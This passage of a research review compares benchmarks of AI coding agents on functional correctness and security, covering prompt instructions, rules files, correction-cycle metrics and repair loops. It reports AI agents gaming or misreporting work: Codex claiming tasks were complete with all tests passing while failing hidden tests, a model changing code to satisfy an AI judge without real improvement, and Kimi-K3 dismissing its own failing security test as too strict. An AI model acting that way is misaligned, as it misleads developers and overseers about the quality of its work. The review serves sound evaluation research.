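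### Functional tests with unstated values

In the direct run, six applications that worked without the requirements failed with them. Two had ordinary programming errors, such as a check that rejected every valid input. The other four were stricter than the functional tests expected:

- One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test registers a user with the password `pass1`.
- One refused to start with the 11-character secret key that the benchmark supplies.
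- One rejected a login request because it contained a `name` field, which the interface description doesn't list for logins.
- One rejected a request that didn't state its content type.

The task descriptions didn't say that five-character passwords had to work. A developer who had asked for a minimum length would want the application to reject `pass1`, yet the benchmark scores an application that does so as broken. Strict code can also block the security tests, which need to register and log in before they attack. In the direct run, the number of applications without a complete security result rose from five to ten.

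The same problem appeared in DualGauge. Farinha examined the 17 tasks where the code became secure but failed a functional test. In seven, the code enforced a security requirement that the test didn't expect. In four, the test demanded some other detail missing from the task description. In another four, the benchmark's software didn't run the code as intended, and in the last two, the agent made a mistake. He made these judgements alone, after seeing the results, and marked several as only probable.

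He then retested the Claude Code applications with longer passwords and keys and with card numbers that pass the standard validity check. With these values, 20 FastAPI applications were working and secure with the requirements and 17 without them. On Flask, the count was 19 in both cases. The FastAPI difference comes from only three scenarios, and he chose the new values after seeing the first results. Still, the retest shows that a few arbitrary test values can determine whether an instruction appears to help or hurt.

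But some functional losses are the agent's fault. If the rule for the download endpoint leads an agent to reject `invoices/march.pdf`, the agent should fail the test, because users need that file. Benchmark builders can separate the two cases by choosing functional test inputs that comply with the security instruction, so that any remaining failure is a real loss of function.

### Reminders, hints and principles

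The next table shows results from several benchmarks for simpler instructions, which have been easier to test. Each cell gives the score without the added instruction, then with it. The last column is the joint score divided by the share of working code.

| Benchmark and agent or model | Added instruction | Works | Joint score | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, Claude Opus 4.5 | general reminder | 86.2% → 84.7% | 56.1% → 66.1% | 65% → 78% |
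| BaxBench, Claude Opus 4.5 | tested weaknesses | 86.2% → 80.9% | 56.1% → 68.6% | 65% → 85% |
| BaxBench, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | security prompt | 52.6% → 53.8% | 34.2% → 38.3% | 65% → 71% |
| CWEval, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | security prompt | 84.9% → 82.4% | 60.5% → 72.3% | 71% → 88% |
| SusVibes, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | correct CWE types | 57.0% → 55.4% | 11.8% → 15.1% | 21% → 27% |
| SusVibes, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | CWE types the agent chose | 57.0% → 50.0% | 11.8% → 14.5% | 21% → 29% |
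| 48 held-out tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | request for secure code | 94.2% → 88.8% | 86.7% → 87.9% | 92% → 99% |

The first two rows come from BaxBench's leaderboard. BaxBench has one prompt that doesn't mention security, one that asks the model to follow security best practices, and one that names every weakness the tests check and asks the model to avoid it. Vero and colleagues use the last prompt to estimate the most a prompt could achieve. They call it unrealistic because a developer can rarely anticipate all of these weaknesses. For Claude Opus 4.5, asking for best practices raised the score by 10 points, compared with 12.5 points for naming the weaknesses.

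In their first experiments, Vero and colleagues found that a general security reminder clearly helped three models that reason before answering, but made no significant difference to the others. They suggest that a model has to reason well to work out which vulnerabilities the reminder refers to.

The SusVibes hints had a smaller effect than the general reminder had on Claude Opus 4.5. Zhao and colleagues listed the CWE types relevant to each task and asked the agent to pay attention to them. In a second version, the agent first chose the likely types from a list. Both versions raised the joint score by about 3 points (five or six of the 186 tasks). The share of working code fell by 2 points when the agent was given the relevant types and by 7 when it chose them itself.

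These gains are small partly because the baseline prompt already told the agent to follow security best practices, so the experiment measured only what the hints added to that instruction. A CWE type also names a mistake without explaining how to avoid it in the code at hand. When the agent chose the types itself, it picked about seven per task, although most tasks had only one, and it still often missed the right one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes focus so much on security that they neglect functional requirements and edge cases.

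Patir and colleagues got a better result when they gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini a general security prompt. On CWEval, 20 tasks went from failing the security test to passing it and 6 went from passing to failing, with no significant loss of function. Most of the gains were in programs that already worked.

Patir and colleagues also tried prompts that named the secure-coding principles relevant to each task. With CWEval and BaxBench weighted equally, this raised the conditional score by 12.4 points over the plain prompt but lowered the joint score by 1.1 points, because fewer programs worked. They conclude that prompts should keep the principles but also tell the model to change only as much code as necessary and to check that the code's behaviour stays the same.

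The last row of the table comes from *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), which ran each task five times. Claude Code's joint score rose by only 1.2 points, or about three of 240 runs. One prompt asked the agent to verify that its code compiled and behaved as specified, while the other asked for code that was both functional and secure. The prompts may therefore differ in more than the mention of security, which could explain part of the drop in functional correctness.

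Whether a test detects functional loss also depends on the tasks it uses. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that task-specific security guidance left the average pass rate on HumanEval almost unchanged, at 79.9% compared with 79.7% without it. But HumanEval tasks, like the functional tasks in the original tests of SafeCoder, seldom call for a security defence, so the benchmark could miss a loss of function in code that handles passwords or file paths.

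### How specific the instruction is

Guo and colleagues ran the most direct test of specificity, giving Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code the same Python tasks with six kinds of guidance. All three harnesses used Qwen3.6, with five runs per task. The table gives the share of all runs whose code worked but was vulnerable.

| Guidance in the prompt | Works but is vulnerable |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
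| One-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 OWASP secure-coding principles | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3% |
| Relevant principle restated for this class of code | 16.7% |
| What the code for this task must check | 6.9% |
| Description of the benchmark's own fix | 8.1% |

Only the last three reductions are statistically clear. For the download endpoint, a general principle might be "validate all input". A version for a class of code could be "when building a file path from user input, resolve it and check that it stays inside the permitted folder". A version for the task itself could say that the endpoint must refuse files in `uploads_private`. Writing that last version requires already knowing the vulnerability, so it isn't practical as a standing rule.

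An OWASP principle directly addressed the vulnerability in 19 of the 27 tasks, and the agents could usually write the defence, yet giving them the principle made no measurable difference. They seem to have had trouble recognising what the principle required in the code. A developer could reasonably call this a poor specification or a lack of capability, so the distinction between the two is less clear here.

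Guidance can also lower the share of code that works but is vulnerable by breaking the code. Guo and colleagues report little loss of working code with the restated principle, so breakage is unlikely to explain the drop in their results.

In a further experiment, software revised the published principles. It ran an agent on training tasks, traced each failure to a gap in the principles and drafted a change. It kept the change only if new runs produced more secure code and the share of working code stayed within a small tolerance. On new tasks from SeCodePLT, a benchmark of short programming tasks, the share of working code that was secure rose from about 80% to at least 97% for all three agents. The joint score rose by 8.9 to 11.6 points, and the agents wrote working code at least as often as before. Security instructions therefore do not have to reduce the amount of working code on tasks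 like these, at least if the people writing them can test for that effect.

### Counting scanner findings

Some studies measure only how many problems a scanner reports. *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?*, a post by thbartle on Cisco's community site, describes a test of Project CodeGuard, a set of security rules that Cisco developed. Two agents based on GPT-5 answered the same 2,717 prompts, but only one could look up 22 rules through a server. Semgrep and, where applicable, CodeQL scanned the resulting code.

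| Prompts | Findings without rules | Findings with rules |
|---|---|---|
| 680 written by Cisco | 107 | 65 |
| 121 from SecurityEval | 66 | 27 |
| 1,916 from CyberSecEval | 242 | 172 |
| Total | 415 | 264 |

The total fell by 36%, and the reduction was statistically significant in all three groups. Cisco has an interest in showing that its rules work, and it designed the 680 prompts to match those rules. The other two groups come from outside benchmarks, and the reduction was largest on one of them, SecurityEval, so Cisco's choice of prompts can't explain the whole effect.

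The post reports no functional tests, so it doesn't show how much of the cleaner code still worked. In its example, the prompt asks for code that decodes and deserializes data from a web request. Without the rules, the agent used Python's `pickle` format, which lets an attacker run code on the server. With the rules, it used JSON, which is safer. That is probably the right choice for a new application, but the code would reject data from any existing client that sends `pickle`. A scanner would record one fewer finding whether or not the change broke existing clients.

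The size of the effect also depends on what is counted. Findings fell by 36% with the rules, but the share of code samples with no findings rose only from about 90% to about 92.5%, because few samples had findings to begin with.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) found a similar drop of about one third in 400 generated web applications after adding a paragraph of OWASP-based requirements to the prompt. Two coding agents showed the same effect. The agreement suggests that instructions reduce the patterns scanners look for, but it doesn't show whether the applications worked as well as before.

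### Two rules that clashed

A rules file can also cost a lot without preventing anything. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a series of tasks in small web projects, with and without a 278-word rules file. Claude Code worked through 20 projects, and the other three agents worked through 12 each. Dhuri checked the results with hidden tests.

One rule required the agents to do exactly what the task specified. Another required them to add idempotency keys, which are labels that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, for example by charging a customer again. The rules conflicted because the tasks didn't specify such keys. Three agents followed the first rule, and their scores moved by less than 2.5 points. Codex followed the rule about keys, and its share of hidden tests passed fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. It passed 100% with a neutral file of the same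 length, so merely having a file didn't cause the drop.

In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. It had written its own tests to match the extra requirement. Those 11 steps come from only four projects, and each agent ran once per condition, so the size of the loss could be quite different in another run.

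The hidden tests follow Dhuri's reading of the conflict. If he had scored agents on whether they followed the rule about keys, Codex would have scored higher than the three agents that ignored it. The same problem arises with `pass1`, except that here the instruction contained the contradiction.

The file had no measurable benefit to offset this loss. Automatic checks flagged 31 possible bugs in the agents' code, but Dhuri read each one and found only false alarms. Because neither condition produced real bugs of the kinds he checked for, the experiment can't show whether the same rules would help on tasks where agents do make such mistakes.

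### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the joint score multiplies the share of code that works by the share of that working code that is secure. In Farinha's direct run, the secure share rose by about 31% and the share of working applications fell by about 19%, both in relative terms. Together they raised the joint score by only 6%, from 17 applications to 18. As with self-critique, the experiment can look like a large success or almost no change, depending on the score. Scanner counts such as Cisco's are even harder to compare, because broken code can lower them.

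The security check also limits which benefits a study can detect. Each BaxBench scenario has between one and four security tests. Using a text search, Farinha found limits on the rate or size of requests in 16 of the 28 applications written with his requirements and in none of those written without them. The search can't show whether these limits worked, but even if they did, they couldn't raise the score because no test checked for them. The prompt that names the tested weaknesses has an advantage because it directs the model only to what the tests measure.

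Specific instructions tend to prevent more vulnerabilities than a reminder does, but they don't always raise the joint score more. Restating a principle for the code at hand helped Guo and colleagues' agents, while naming the relevant principles slightly lowered the joint score in Patir and colleagues' study. This is probably partly because a precise demand gives the agent more opportunities to change behaviour that a functional test depends on. The choice of model probably matters too. A strong model may be able to work out the details from a general reminder, as Claude Opus 4.5's results on BaxBench suggest, whereas Qwen3.6 benefited little from one.

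The effect of an instruction also depends on how secure the agent's code is without it, because an instruction can prevent only mistakes the agent would otherwise have made. In the 48-task experiment, 92% of Claude Code's working programs were already secure without the security prompt, so a perfect instruction could have added at most 7.5 points to the joint score unless it also made more programs work. An instruction could help far more on LSCBench, where about three quarters of the working code was vulnerable.

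## Counting correction cycles

The number of correction cycles distinguishes an agent that writes a safe download endpoint on the first try from one that needs two fault reports. But the number means little unless the researcher also states who reported the faults and how tasks the agent never solved were handled.

### Who starts a cycle

A correction cycle is one round in which a fault is reported and the agent revises its code. The count is zero if the first submission passes. The table shows where the fault report can come from.

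| Source of the report | What starts the cycle | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own tests | A test the agent chose to run fails | Computing time |
| An outside check | A scanner raises an alert, a test fails or an attack succeeds | Computing time and the work of building the check |
| A person | A reviewer finds a fault and asks for a change | The reviewer's time |

Correction counts based on different sources can't be compared. Suppose one agent goes through 12 rounds of failing tests and fixes before it submits a correct endpoint, while another submits its first draft and then fixes one leak that a reviewer found. The totals are 12 and 1 if both failed tests and review findings count, but 0 and 1 if only review findings count, which reverses the order of the two agents.

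The count also depends on how the reviewer reports the faults. Listing the missing path check and the missing slash in one message starts one cycle, while reporting them in separate messages starts two.

Researchers also number the rounds differently. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) calls the first draft step 0 and the first repair step 1. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first draft round 1, so its round 5 scores come after at most four corrections.

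Even a single correction cycle can give agents different context. Le and colleagues sent fault reports to SWE-agent in the middle of its session. For Claude Code, they started a new session and added the report to the prompt, so the agent no longer had its earlier conversation.

### Averages and unsolved tasks

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and may use up to five correction cycles on each. A task is solved when the code works and passes the security check. The agent solves three tasks without any correction, two after one cycle, one after two cycles and one after four. It never solves the other three.

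The mean over the solved tasks is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 4) / 7, or 1.14 cycles. It excludes the three failures, so an agent that solved only the three easiest tasks would have a mean of 0, the best possible score.

A cumulative curve includes the failures because it gives the share of all ten tasks solved within each limit:

| Cycles allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
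| Tasks solved | 30% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |

To get a single number that includes the failures, researchers can count each unsolved task as having used the full limit:

`capped mean = (cycles used on solved tasks + limit × unsolved tasks) / all tasks`

The capped mean here is (8 + 5 × 3) / 10 = 2.3 cycles. The agent that solved only three tasks would have a capped mean of 3.5, so it no longer looks better. Adding up the unsolved shares from the curve for limits 0 to 4 gives the same capped mean, 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.3.

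The capped mean depends on the limit. If the limit were ten and the agent still failed the same three tasks, the mean would be 3.8. Two capped means are comparable only if their limits are the same. Readers can still compare two curves with different limits, up to the lower limit.

### Repair@k

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Repair@k, the share of faulty programs that pass their tests after k rounds of repair. It resembles pass@k, except that each attempt starts from the previous program and a report on what is wrong with it, so the attempts are not independent.

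*FeedbackEval* also uses a different denominator from the cumulative curve, because every task in it begins with a faulty program. In the example, seven of the ten first drafts were faulty. The agent fixed two of them in one cycle, so Repair@1 is 2/7, or 29%, compared with 50% on the curve. Repair@4 is 4/7, or 57%, compared with 70% on the curve.

Dai and colleagues tested five models on 572 faulty Python programs and varied the feedback. The table gives the average Repair@1.

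| Feedback | Repair@1 |
|---|---|
| Test results, code-checker messages and expert advice together | 63.6% |
| Advice from a model that had seen the correct solution | 62.9% |
| Results of the failing tests | 57.9% |
| A fixed message that the code is wrong | 53.1% |
| Messages from a static code checker | 49.2% |
| Advice from a model that had not seen the solution | 48.8% |

Advice from a model that did not have the solution led to worse results than telling the agent only that its code was wrong. Poor advice can evidently misdirect a repair.

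The kind of feedback mattered more than an extra round or two. On the 178 tasks from real projects, one round with test results repaired an average of 50.3% of the programs, and three rounds repaired 56.8%. Three rounds with the fixed message repaired 49.4%. The same tests also decided the score, so the models could fit their code to them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and none of the tasks tested security.

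### Whether three rounds are enough

Many programming tools stop after three or five repairs, usually without evidence for that limit. In July 2026, Kiecker and colleagues tested the limit by allowing up to ten repairs in six workflows, each with three inexpensive models. The table shows how much each repair raised the number of completed tasks over the previous step. The last column is the product of the later increases, and is approximate because the figures are averages over the three models.

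| Workflow | Kind of task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repairs 4 to 10 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat with a model | writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 26% |
| CASCADE | writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 1% |
| INTERVENOR | writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 4% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | writing code | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in the first prompt | writing code | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 3% |
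| LDB | translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1% |

Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three to four repairs produce most of the gain. Three repairs were nearly enough in five of the workflows, but in the plain chat, stopping after three would have missed about a fifth of the tasks that the models completed by the tenth repair.

The two OpenCodeInterpreter rows differ only in whether the first prompt included the tests. Without the tests, nearly every first draft failed, and one repair fixed most of the failures. This is probably because the benchmark's task descriptions usually don't name the function to write, so the name first appeared in the error message. A correction cycle can reflect missing information instead of a mistake by the model. The same applies to security. If an agent receives the path rule only after a reviewer finds a leak, it needs a correction cycle that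 including the rule in the first prompt might have prevented.

None of these tasks tested security. Stronger models may also need fewer repairs, as Kiecker and colleagues point out.

### A second round of security repair

In *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) tested repeated repair of security faults in PHP, JavaScript and Python versions of a web application for managing courses. All functional tests passed at the start, but 26 security tests failed. For each failing test, a model received the test and some of the code, explained the fault and wrote a patch. Cheng then reran that security test and all the functional tests.

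A fault counted as fixed only if the patch broke no functional test. ChatGPT-5 and GLM-5 each fixed 8 of the 26 faults in one round. With up to two rounds, ChatGPT-5 fixed 17 and GLM-5 fixed 20. Together they made 40 of the 52 security tests pass, but three of those patches broke a functional test and didn't count.

Cheng describes the budgets as matched, but the two-round version allows an extra attempt and supplies code files that were missing from the first prompt. The gain could come from the feedback, the extra attempt or the extra files. To separate these, he would have needed a comparison in which the model made two fresh attempts with all the files.

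The model was also shown the exact test used to evaluate its patch, which makes repair easier than it would be for a developer with only a vague bug report. Cheng reran only one security test per patch, so he couldn't tell whether the patch had introduced a different vulnerability.

### Corrections based on real attacks

FALCON, the system developed by Le and colleagues in October 2026, attacks the code and reports successful attacks to the coding model. Each round has five steps:

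1. An attacker model writes 5 to 10 short scripts for each changed function. The scripts call the function with hostile input, but they don't say what the correct result would be.
2. Software discards scripts that replace the function under attack or carry out the dangerous operation themselves, since these would "succeed" against secure code too.
3. The remaining scripts run in an isolated copy of the project, and software records the results and side effects.
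4. A verifier looks for crashes and for the signs of known kinds of attack. A judging model decides the unclear cases from the record, without seeing the code.
5. If an attack succeeded, the coding model receives the script, the record and the reason for the verdict, and revises the code.

For the download endpoint, a script might put a marked file in the neighbouring folder `uploads_private` and request it through the endpoint. If the reply contains the mark, the attack worked. Because the script creates the folder itself, it can expose the missing slash even on a server that has no such folder, but the attacker model still has to generate this attack.

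Le and colleagues compared FALCON with three other sources of feedback on CWEval's 119 tasks. GPT-5.4-mini wrote and revised the code, and programs counted as working and secure if they passed CWEval's hidden tests. The round columns give the number of such programs, calculated from the results for each language. The last column gives the increase in the share of programs that the feedback source itself rated secure.

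| Source of feedback | First draft | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Rise by its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 73 | 97 | 100 | 103 | 103 | 33.3 points |
| CodeQL | 73 | 77 | 78 | 81 | 81 | 5.0 points |
| Model that judges the source code | 72 | 72 | 70 | 75 | 72 | 16.0 points |
| Model that writes attack tests with expected results | 73 | 75 | 77 | 73 | 71 | 11.8 points |

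With FALCON, the joint score rose from 61.3% to 86.6%, and 24 of the 30 additional tasks came from the first correction. With CodeQL, the joint score rose by 6.7 points.

By the end, the judging model rated 19 more programs as secure than at the start, but the number of programs that were both working and secure had not changed. The coding model's changes satisfied the judge without improving the code overall. A study that used the same judge to guide the repairs and score the results would have reported a 16-point improvement.

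FALCON helped less in real projects. On the 186 SusVibes tasks, it raised the joint scores of four models by 3 to 5 points, averaged over three harnesses. GPT-5.4, for example, went from 20.3% to 25.3%. Averaged the same way, the share of working code didn't fall for any of the four models. The gain may be smaller because the attacker model has more trouble finding the weak point in a large project, and code that survives its attacks isn't sent back for correction.

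### Revisions that break correct code

More rounds can also make code worse. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, revise 30 faulty Python functions three times each, even if an earlier revision was already correct. They repeated this five times per function, for a total of 150 runs with each kind of feedback. The table shows the results when the model received an up-to-date report on failing tests before each revision.

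| | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct now | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Correct now or at an earlier revision | 82.0% | 84.7% | 85.3% |

The second row can never fall, because it keeps counting a correct program after the model has broken it. In 16% of the runs, the model had written a correct program but broken it by the third revision. Reporting only the second row would make it look as if every round helped.

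Gao and colleagues give a formula for when another round does harm. Let q be the share of programs that are currently correct, α the chance that a revision fixes a wrong program, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. Revising every program again lowers the share of correct programs if:

`q > α / (α + β)`

The table is enough to estimate both chances for the second revision. Of the 150 programs, 123 were correct after the first revision. The second revision fixed 4 of the 27 wrong programs (α is about 0.15) and broke 26 of the 123 correct ones (β is about 0.21), so the threshold is about 41%. Since 82% of the programs were already correct, revising all of them did far more harm than good. But the two chances change from round to round. By the same threshold, the third revision should also have done harm, yet the share of correct programs rose slightly.

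This experiment forced the model to continue, which a sensible harness would not do. In a second experiment, the prompt allowed the model to leave the code unchanged, and the model broke only 5 of 135 correct programs when given an up-to-date report. In all five cases, it replied that it was done without including any code, so a better harness would have kept the correct version. The tasks were also short functions without security tests, and the model is small and old.

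Out-of-date feedback caused more damage. Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, broke 34 of 135 correct programs when given a failure report about an earlier version, compared with 4 of 135 when the report was up to date. In one task, the program had to shift letters by 4 places in the alphabet, but an earlier version had shifted them by 12. After reading the old report, the smaller model changed the correct 4 back to 12 in all five repetitions. A developer could cause the same problem by pasting in a scanner report that predates the agent's fix.

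One safeguard is to keep the last version that passed a set of tests and reject any revision that fails them. Gao and colleagues tried this with the smaller model. The model broke 13 of 135 correct programs without the safeguard and none with it. But it also fixed fewer wrong programs with the safeguard, 93 of 135 instead of 100. These results don't show a clear overall benefit, partly because all 13 broken programs came from three tasks.

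### New security faults

Repeated revision can also add vulnerabilities. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, October 2026), a systematic review of 628 studies, describes an experiment in which GPT-4o repeatedly tried to improve ten secure programs in C and Java. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. A percentage increase needs a nonzero baseline, so this figure presumably compares later rounds with early ones, not with the secure originals.

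Kadam also cites a study in which researchers added a static scanner to check each revision. The rate of latent degradation, meaning a loss of security that the checks don't detect, rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. The scanner's rules look for dangerous code and can miss the removal of a defence. If an agent deletes the path check from the download endpoint, for example, a simple rule may not flag it.

These two results don't give a general rate of new faults per correction cycle. The first experiment used requests for open-ended improvements, not for the repair of a reported fault, and both results depend on how the researchers detected vulnerabilities.

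In another study that Kadam reviews, the loop accepted a revision only if the program did no worse on its tests. Over ten rounds, the share of programs that the scanner Bandit flagged fell from 45.1% to 13.4%, and the share that passed their tests rose from 36.7% to 46.6%. Bandit also guided the repairs, so the drop in findings may overstate the gain in security.

### When the requirements change

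A follow-up message isn't always a correction, since the developer may be asking for a new feature or have changed their mind. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tests such follow-ups with MT-Sec, a benchmark of 2,376 three-message tasks. These tasks are based on 792 single-prompt tasks and lead to the same final programs, so the original functional and security tests can be reused.

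In an expansion task, the developer asks for a new feature in each message. In an editing task, the developer later revises an earlier request, and in a refactoring task, the developer asks for cleaner code that does the same thing. The table gives the joint scores.

| Model or agent | Single prompt | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.9% | 30.8% | 41.7% | 47.7% |
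| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 34.9% | 40.0% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5 in Codex | 50.1% | 29.0% | 35.6% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 in Aider | 53.0% | 25.7% | 38.8% | 43.0% |

Most of the loss comes from broken code. In expansion tasks, the share of GPT-5's programs that worked fell from 62% to 47%, while the share of working programs that were secure fell from 82% to 75%.

In tests by Rawal and colleagues, o4-mini scored 57% with a single prompt but 39% on expansion tasks from the same source. The longer conversation doesn't explain the drop, because the model still scored 58% when two unrelated requests came before the real one. The difficulty seems to lie in changing earlier code to fit a new request.

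The form of the answer also affects results. In editing tasks, o4-mini scored 48.1% when it rewrote the whole program after each message and 37.7% when it supplied only the changed lines. The share of its programs that worked but were insecure was 14.5% with full rewrites and 19.2% with changed lines only. This is relevant to correction cycles because coding agents usually edit parts of files, although they can also run the result and notice a bad edit.

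Repeating a security instruction doesn't always help. On expansion tasks, o4-mini scored 30.6% without a security policy, 35.5% with the policy in the last message and 32.3% with the policy in every message. In some cases, a model wrote the right protection early, then reinterpreted it and introduced an error when the policy appeared again. The differences are small, and DeepSeek-V3 did better with the policy in every message than only in the last.

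Rawal and colleagues fixed the number of messages in MT-Sec at three and scored only the final program, so the number of messages isn't a count of correction cycles. They also ran one small experiment with real corrections, in which the agent Aider could see the results of the tests that decided the score. With o3 as the model, up to three retries raised Aider's joint score on expansion tasks from 37.8% to 92.7%. Few developers have a complete set of security tests to show their agent, so 92.7% is closer to an upper limit than to a normal result.

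### Cost per secure solution

An agent can solve more tasks simply because it is allowed to spend more. The cost per secure solution takes this into account:

`cost per secure solution = cost of all attempts, including failed ones / number of working and secure solutions`

Suppose that every first draft and every correction in the ten-task example costs $1, and that the agent stops working on a task once it is solved.

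| Limit on cycles | Tasks solved | Drafts and corrections | Cost per secure solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | $3.33 |
| 1 | 5 | 17 | $3.40 |
| 2 | 6 | 22 | $3.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 26 | $4.33 |
| 4 | 7 | 30 | $4.29 |
| 5 | 7 | 33 | $4.71 |

The last solutions cost more than the average. Raising the limit from two to four cycles costs $8 and yields one more solution, and the fifth cycle costs $3 and yields none. Actual costs are less even because a model usually has to read a longer conversation with each correction. If a person has to find the faults, their time may cost more than running the agent.

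### Correction or a fresh start

The money spent on corrections could instead pay for new attempts from scratch. A fair comparison uses the same budget and the same check for both methods. The check's results show the agent what to fix when it makes corrections, or show which of the new attempts succeeded.

In the example, a limit of two cycles solves 60% of the tasks with 22 drafts and corrections. If fresh attempts succeed 30% of the time on every task, up to three attempts per task would solve 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, which is slightly better than corrections. This would also take about 22 attempts on average if the agent stops at the first success. But if the agent always solves the three easy tasks and never solves the other seven from scratch, fresh attempts would still solve only 30%, half as many as corrections. The first-draft score is 30% in both cases, so an evaluation must run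 both methods to find out which solves more tasks.

Kadam ran such a comparison for ten techniques on four models, with 4, 8 or 16 model calls per task. Software chose one program from the fresh attempts, using a ranking based largely on a static code analyser. Fresh attempts with this ranking matched or beat self-criticism and review by a second agent in at least 13 of 16 comparisons on measures that the ranking didn't use, including CWEval and BaxBench. A loop that sent the analyser's findings back to the model beat fresh attempts only on the number of problems the analyser found.

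Kadam tested 66 published techniques on one model. Of these, 51 did better than a single attempt, but only one clearly did better than fresh attempts using the same number of calls. Chance alone would produce about one such result. Much of the benefit that papers attribute to a technique may therefore come from the extra calls it uses.

Results could differ when the feedback contains a working attack. Le and colleagues didn't compare FALCON with fresh attempts, but one correction raised GPT-5.4-mini's joint score on CWEval by 20 points. Peng and colleagues had earlier found that going from one attempt to 50 with perfect selection raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's score on the same benchmark by 17 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 34. The models are too different for a firm conclusion, but a concrete report of an attack may well help as much as many fresh attempts.

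### What a low count can mean

An agent may need few correction cycles because it wrote good code or because it received weak feedback. Le and colleagues tried different attacker models on the same programs, which GPT-5.4 had written for CWEval. With 5 to 10 scripts per task, the small model GPT-OSS-20B found a successful attack on 17% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 on 36%. The stronger attacker would start a correction cycle on about twice as many tasks, so the same code would appear to need more correction.

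A low count can also mean that the agent stopped too soon, so comparing counts alone can make a worse stopping rule look better. Gao and colleagues replayed their 900 recorded runs under different stopping rules. When the model stopped as soon as it declared its work finished, it used an average of 1.03 rounds, but 29.5% of the programs it accepted were wrong. When it also had to pass the tests it could see, it used an average of 1.55 rounds, and only 2.4% of the accepted programs were wrong. The share of runs that ended with an accepted, correct program rose from 70.3% to 77.8%.

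## Separate measures or a single score

A researcher can report an agent's four scores separately or combine them into one number. The argument for keeping them apart has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each measure can change without a matching change in the others.
2. Each kind of failure calls for a different remedy.
3. Therefore, a single number doesn't show a developer what to fix.

Both premises are only partly true, but the conclusion survives in a weaker form.

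### How far the measures move independently

An experiment on LSCBench supports the first premise. Wu and colleagues reran four of their six models on all 450 tasks, adding to each task one sentence that asked for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. Each cell gives the result without the sentence, then with it.

| Model | Works | Joint score | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% | 27.7% → 52.7% |
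| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% | 24.6% → 41.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 24.5% → 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% | 24.5% → 27.1% |

For the first three models, the joint score rose by 16 to 22 points while the share of working code hardly changed, so functional tests alone would not have shown the improvement.

Instruction following can improve while functional correctness gets worse. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) added five instructions to ordinary programming tasks, such as a maximum line length or a documentation format. When GPT-5 received all five in one prompt, it followed them all on 34.4% of tasks, and its functional score fell by 1.9% in relative terms. When it received them one at a time, it followed all five on 48.5% of tasks, but its functional score fell by 5.5%.

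The measures are related, but not closely enough for one to replace another. The joint score can't exceed the functional score, and a correction cycle starts only when some check fails. Kadam found that security rises with general capability across thirteen current models, so a capability score would predict part of the security score. But a capability score is a poor guide to choosing among strong models. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi-K3 wrote working code for almost the same share of LSCBench tasks, but Fable 5's code was secure much more often.

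### Whether each failure has its own remedy

The reminder experiment gives less support to the second premise. Without the one-sentence reminder, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the same security score for working code, 24.5%. The reminder raised GLM-5.3's score by 19 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by less than 3. Equal scores therefore didn't mean that the same remedy would work for both models.

A low security score can have several causes. Patir and colleagues point out that a model may lack knowledge of the relevant practice, fail to recognise that it applies, or put the check in the wrong place. Wu and colleagues' experts read failed attempts on LSCBench and found that different models tended to fail in different ways. Kimi-K3 sometimes found a security problem with its own tests and then dismissed the test as too strict. GLM-5.3 wrote checks that the program never called. Many of Qwen3.8-Max's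 failures were deadlocks and other faults that appear only when the program runs. The security score does not distinguish between these problems, although a developer would need to respond differently to each.

One remedy can also improve several measures. Patir and colleagues found that using the Codex harness on CWEval raised both the functional score and the security of working code. Separate scores therefore help narrow down the cause of a failure, but someone still has to read failed runs or try a remedy to find it.

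### The case for separate benchmarks

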